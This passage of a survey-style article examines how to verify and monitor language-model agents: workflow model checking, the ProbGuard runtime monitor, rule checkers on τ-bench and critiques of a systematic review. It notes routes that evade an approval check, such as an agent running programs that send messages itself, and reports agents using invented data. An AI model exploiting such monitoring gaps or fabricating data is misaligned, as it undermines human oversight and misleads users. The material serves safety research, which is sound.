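| Observations | The text that the program puts in the model's prompt | Yes |
| Observation function | How that text depends on the hidden state | Rarely |
| Reward | A score for the result | In training, but in ordinary use there may be none |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | Yes, because the designer chooses it |
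| Policy | The network | The designer can run it but can't read it as a rule |

*Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats everything the model writes in one call as a single action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs of 1,000 pieces, so value iteration could not evaluate all the actions in even one state. The paper describes the transitions as "usually unknown".

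Anyone with the network's parameters can calculate the probability of a given output for a given prompt. To find the probability of a harmful event, they would need these probabilities for every prompt that could arise, and they would need T to know which prompts those are.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the hidden state by using the whole interaction history as the state. The Markov property then holds automatically, because the state includes everything the agent has seen and done. But the history gets longer at every step, so the agent never returns to an earlier state during a task. Theorems that rely on repeat visits therefore don't apply, as is also the case for a memory store that keeps growing.

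### Training without knowing T

The tuple is still useful for organising training data. Luo and colleagues wanted to apply reinforcement learning to agents written in different software frameworks, whose internal logic varies widely. Their system records each run and keeps only the calls to the model being trained, storing each call as an input, an output and a reward.

Consider an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. It calls the model twice, once to write a search query and once to write the answer from the passages found. A run therefore gives two records:

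1. the question, the query, no reward yet
2. the question and passages, the answer, a score for the answer

The system then assigns the final score to both calls. Suppose four runs on the same question score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The average is 0.4, so training makes the query and answer from the first run more likely and those from the last run less likely. If the first run succeeded by luck despite a poor query, training still reinforces that query. Luo and colleagues leave a finer division of credit to later work.

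The paper reports steady improvement on three tasks: writing database queries, answering questions from Wikipedia and solving maths problems with a calculator. The method never uses the transition function T, so it works with many kinds of agent but gives no bound on what the trained agent will do.

### A review of 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. They rated the evidence for nine claims using GRADE, a scheme for judging how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Seven claims received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The table shows six of the nine claims.

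| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
| Over 90% of translations into temporal logic are valid formulas | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into a planning language are correct | One benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
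| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely | One study | Very Low |

These ratings are fairly lenient. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High and marked it down from there.

The selection of studies is also unreliable. One author did the original screening and kept no record of the individual decisions. In September, three authors screened 37 records from a repeated search and agreed on 32. But the repeated search found only 13 of the original 38 studies. It also found 11 others that all three would have included, ten of which already existed in May. The review is therefore a better guide to what kinds of method exist than to how common or effective they are.

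### Valid translations of the wrong problem

In the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), one file defines the possible actions and their effects, and another lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A conventional planner can then find a plan that provably reaches the goal as written. A language model can translate a user's request into the second file, but the proof is useful only if the translation is right.

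Suppose the user asks for a Worn machine to be serviced, but the translation gives Good as both the machine's initial state and its goal state. The file is valid, and the planner solves it with an empty plan, so the machine is not serviced.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *Planetarium* to detect such errors. It has 145,918 descriptions of problems about stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, each paired with a correct file. A model's file counts as correct if renaming its objects can give the same starting state and set of goal states as the paired file. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were valid and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. The best model after extra training on the task got 34.2% correct.

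Some of these errors were matters of form. The models often added object types that the given problem didn't use, and accuracy rose a good deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions. The models are also old. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair. The model got 26.7% right, or 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On similar problems from another benchmark, where a program had generated the descriptions from the correct files, it got 84.2% right without an example. The review's range is therefore not a general error rate for translation.

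Automatic checks miss many of these errors. Rosa and colleagues' system accepts a file only if it is valid, a planner can solve it, and a second call to the language model classifies it as matching the description. With the worked example, the system accepted 35 of the 60 Planetarium files, but 12 of those 35 did not match the correct file. In a manual review of 24 cases, people agreed with the language model's classification in 13, about the rate expected if its classifications were random.

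### Checking a workflow before it runs

Model checking works well for agents whose designers fix the order of the steps. Suppose an office agent reads a request, drafts a reply, waits for a person to approve it, then sends it. The designer has also added a shortcut that lets urgent requests go straight from "draft" to "send". The property to check is that no reply goes out before a person has approved it.

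The checker pairs each step with one bit of memory, which records whether a person has approved the reply. It then follows every route from the start:

- (read, no) → (draft, no) → (approve, yes) → (send, yes)
- (read, no) → (draft, no) → (send, no)

The pair (send, no) violates the property, and the designer can see from the route to it that the shortcut is the cause. Once the designer removes the shortcut, no route leads to (send, no), and the property holds for every request, whatever the language model writes in its drafts.

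Like "never Broken" for the machine that wears out, this guarantee depends only on which transitions are impossible, not on any probabilities. It is easier to trust that those transitions are impossible here, because conventional software, rather than the language model, controls which step can follow which.

Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks. In a test on 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy about human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

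The graph doesn't represent anything that happens inside a step, such as what the draft says or whether the person read it before approving it. If the agent can run arbitrary programs during the "draft" step, one of those programs could send the message itself, and the real system would have a route that the graph lacks.

Some researchers instead have a language model turn a written plan into a graph and its requirements into a formula, and a model checker then checks the graph against the formula. In one study in the review, GPT-5 judged whether plans met their requirements with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.3%. But nobody had verified that the graphs represented the plans correctly, so this approach may have the same problem as the PDDL translations.

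### Plans that don't exist yet

Many agents have no fixed workflow to check. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes between executing a policy and generating one. A Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of computers in a desired configuration, applies corrections that a developer wrote beforehand. An agent built on a language model can take a goal stated in ordinary language and work out a new course of action, using tools and acting in an environment that nobody has fully modelled for the task.

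Foster acknowledges that the network is a fixed function while it runs. In the tuple's terms, the agent follows a single policy π throughout, and each new goal gives it a new history to respond to. This doesn't make the agent easier to check, because a model checker would still need T and the action probabilities for every possible history.

An alternative is to prove the property for every policy the agent could follow. The checker then calculates the highest probability of harm over all policies. For the machine that wears out, this probability is 1, but it falls to 0 if a shield blocks the agent from running the machine when it is Worn.

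A proof that covers every policy is therefore a proof about the actions available to the agent. An agent that can run any program on a connected computer will fail almost any such check, because some sequence of its actions does harm. If its tools cannot do the harm being checked for, it will pass whatever its neural network computes. Foster points out that every real agent is limited by its action vocabulary, interfaces, permissions and computing power. A designer can specify most of these limits exactly, which makes them a good place to look for guarantees. But they may also prevent the agent from doing its task. For example, withholding permission to send email blocks useful messages as well as harmful ones.

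### Predicting a violation

A runtime monitor doesn't need the agent's whole plan in advance. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from records of an agent's earlier runs and uses it to estimate the chance that the current run will stay safe. The monitor intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold.

One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state in the chain specifies whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes have passed. The transition probabilities come from counting recorded steps. Of the 184 steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, 31 led to a state with the stove on, so that transition gets a probability of about 17%.

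Suppose the rest of the chain is as follows, with a run ending safely when the robot turns the stove off:

| Present state | Turns stove off | In kitchen, stove on | Away, stove on | Away too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In kitchen, stove on | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Away, stove on | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

Let k and w be the probabilities of an eventual violation from the kitchen and from elsewhere. Then

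k = 0.3k + 0.1w

w = 0.8k + 0.2

so k = 3.2% and w = 22.6%. The chance of staying safe is 96.8% while the robot is in the kitchen and drops to 77.4% when it leaves. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot walks out, before it has broken the rule.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini:

| When the chance of staying safe falls below the threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
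|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the agent (threshold 90%) | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop the agent (threshold 50%) | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent (threshold 90%) | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The fall from 40.6% to 14.1% is the 65% reduction that Dantas and colleagues cite. The agent completed 47.7% of its tasks with the monitor, which is 80.4% of the rate without it. Dantas and colleagues give the 80.4% as the completion rate.

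The warning times come from a separate test on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 70%. At that setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario tested, so the extra time is of little use.

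ProbGuard has a theorem showing that, given enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is close to the true one with high confidence. For the household agents, guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task, so the theorem doesn't apply to their results, although the monitor still worked well.

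The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts form a Markov state, and the ProbGuard paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover a poor choice of facts. For example, the three facts above are not enough if a robot with several errands is more likely to forget the stove. The chain also describes an agent that receives no warnings, so it may no longer be accurate once a warning changes what the agent does.

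### Blocked actions and finished tasks

Other monitors check each action against a set of rules and block actions that break them. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with two small open models on the τ-bench benchmark, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under written rules. In the simplest design, the agent acts directly. In another, the same model also plans each step, checks each proposed action against the rules, and can send an action back for revision.

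A run counts as a success if it ends with the correct records in the database, and as a safe success if the agent also broke no rules:

| Model and tasks | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, with checker | Safe success, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
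| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

For GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke rules, but safe successes stayed below 1%. Safe successes were at least as common with the checker as without it, so the table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues, who list this study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. The agents also failed most tasks, so even a perfect checker could not have produced many safe successes.

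The 94.1% is hard to interpret. A separate audit found that GPT-OSS-20B used invented data in 93.7% of its retail runs across all designs. The checker and the audit probably counted different things as violations.

The checker increased the number of calls to the model by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Sah and colleagues report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and repeated itself or stalled.

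Dantas and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why this happens. Histories that include a refusal may be rare in training, so the model makes more mistakes after a block, and each mistake leads to an even less familiar history. In imitation learning, it is known that when mistakes compound this way, their number over T steps can grow in proportion to T² instead of T.

The checker in this study is much weaker than the shields that Alshiekh and colleagues proved correct. It is a language model that has not been proved correct, and after three rejections in a row the system carries out the last proposal, though this happened in only 28 runs. Even a perfect shield doesn't ensure success, because an owner who does nothing but service the machine also satisfies it.

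Steering the agent towards a permitted action may work better than blocking a forbidden one. The review describes Agent-C, which restricts the model's choice of words while it writes a tool call, so that the finished call obeys the rules. With this method, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%. The 100% figure covers only compliance with the written rules, in retail and airline settings like those of τ-bench.

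### Running the same task again

An agent that completes a task safely once may not do so the next time. Kwok and colleagues pooled all the attempts on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. At least one attempt was correct for 98.9% of the tasks. Their own system, which makes several attempts at each task and uses a language model to choose the best, solved 86.5%. Many failures happen on tasks that some agent can do. But the pool mixes models and software, so it doesn't measure how much one agent varies between attempts.

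An agent that can solve a task may not solve it reliably. If each attempt independently has an 80% chance of success, the agent is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts but has only a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight. The second figure matters more to someone who gives an agent the same job every day.

Using a verifier to choose among several attempts helps, but the choice can also be wrong. Kwok and colleagues gave their verifier pairs of attempts at the same task, one correct and one failed, and its best version scored the correct attempt higher in 78.3% of cases.

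An agent's runs can also differ when its choices are not random. Sah and colleagues ran each task three times with the agent set to pick its most likely output, while the simulated customer's replies varied. Without a checker, GLM-4-9B's success rate of 28.7% on the airline tasks still had a standard error of 4.2 points. When the customer replies differently, the agent's history changes, and a fixed policy can then choose a different action. Three runs are too few to show which tasks the agent can complete reliably.
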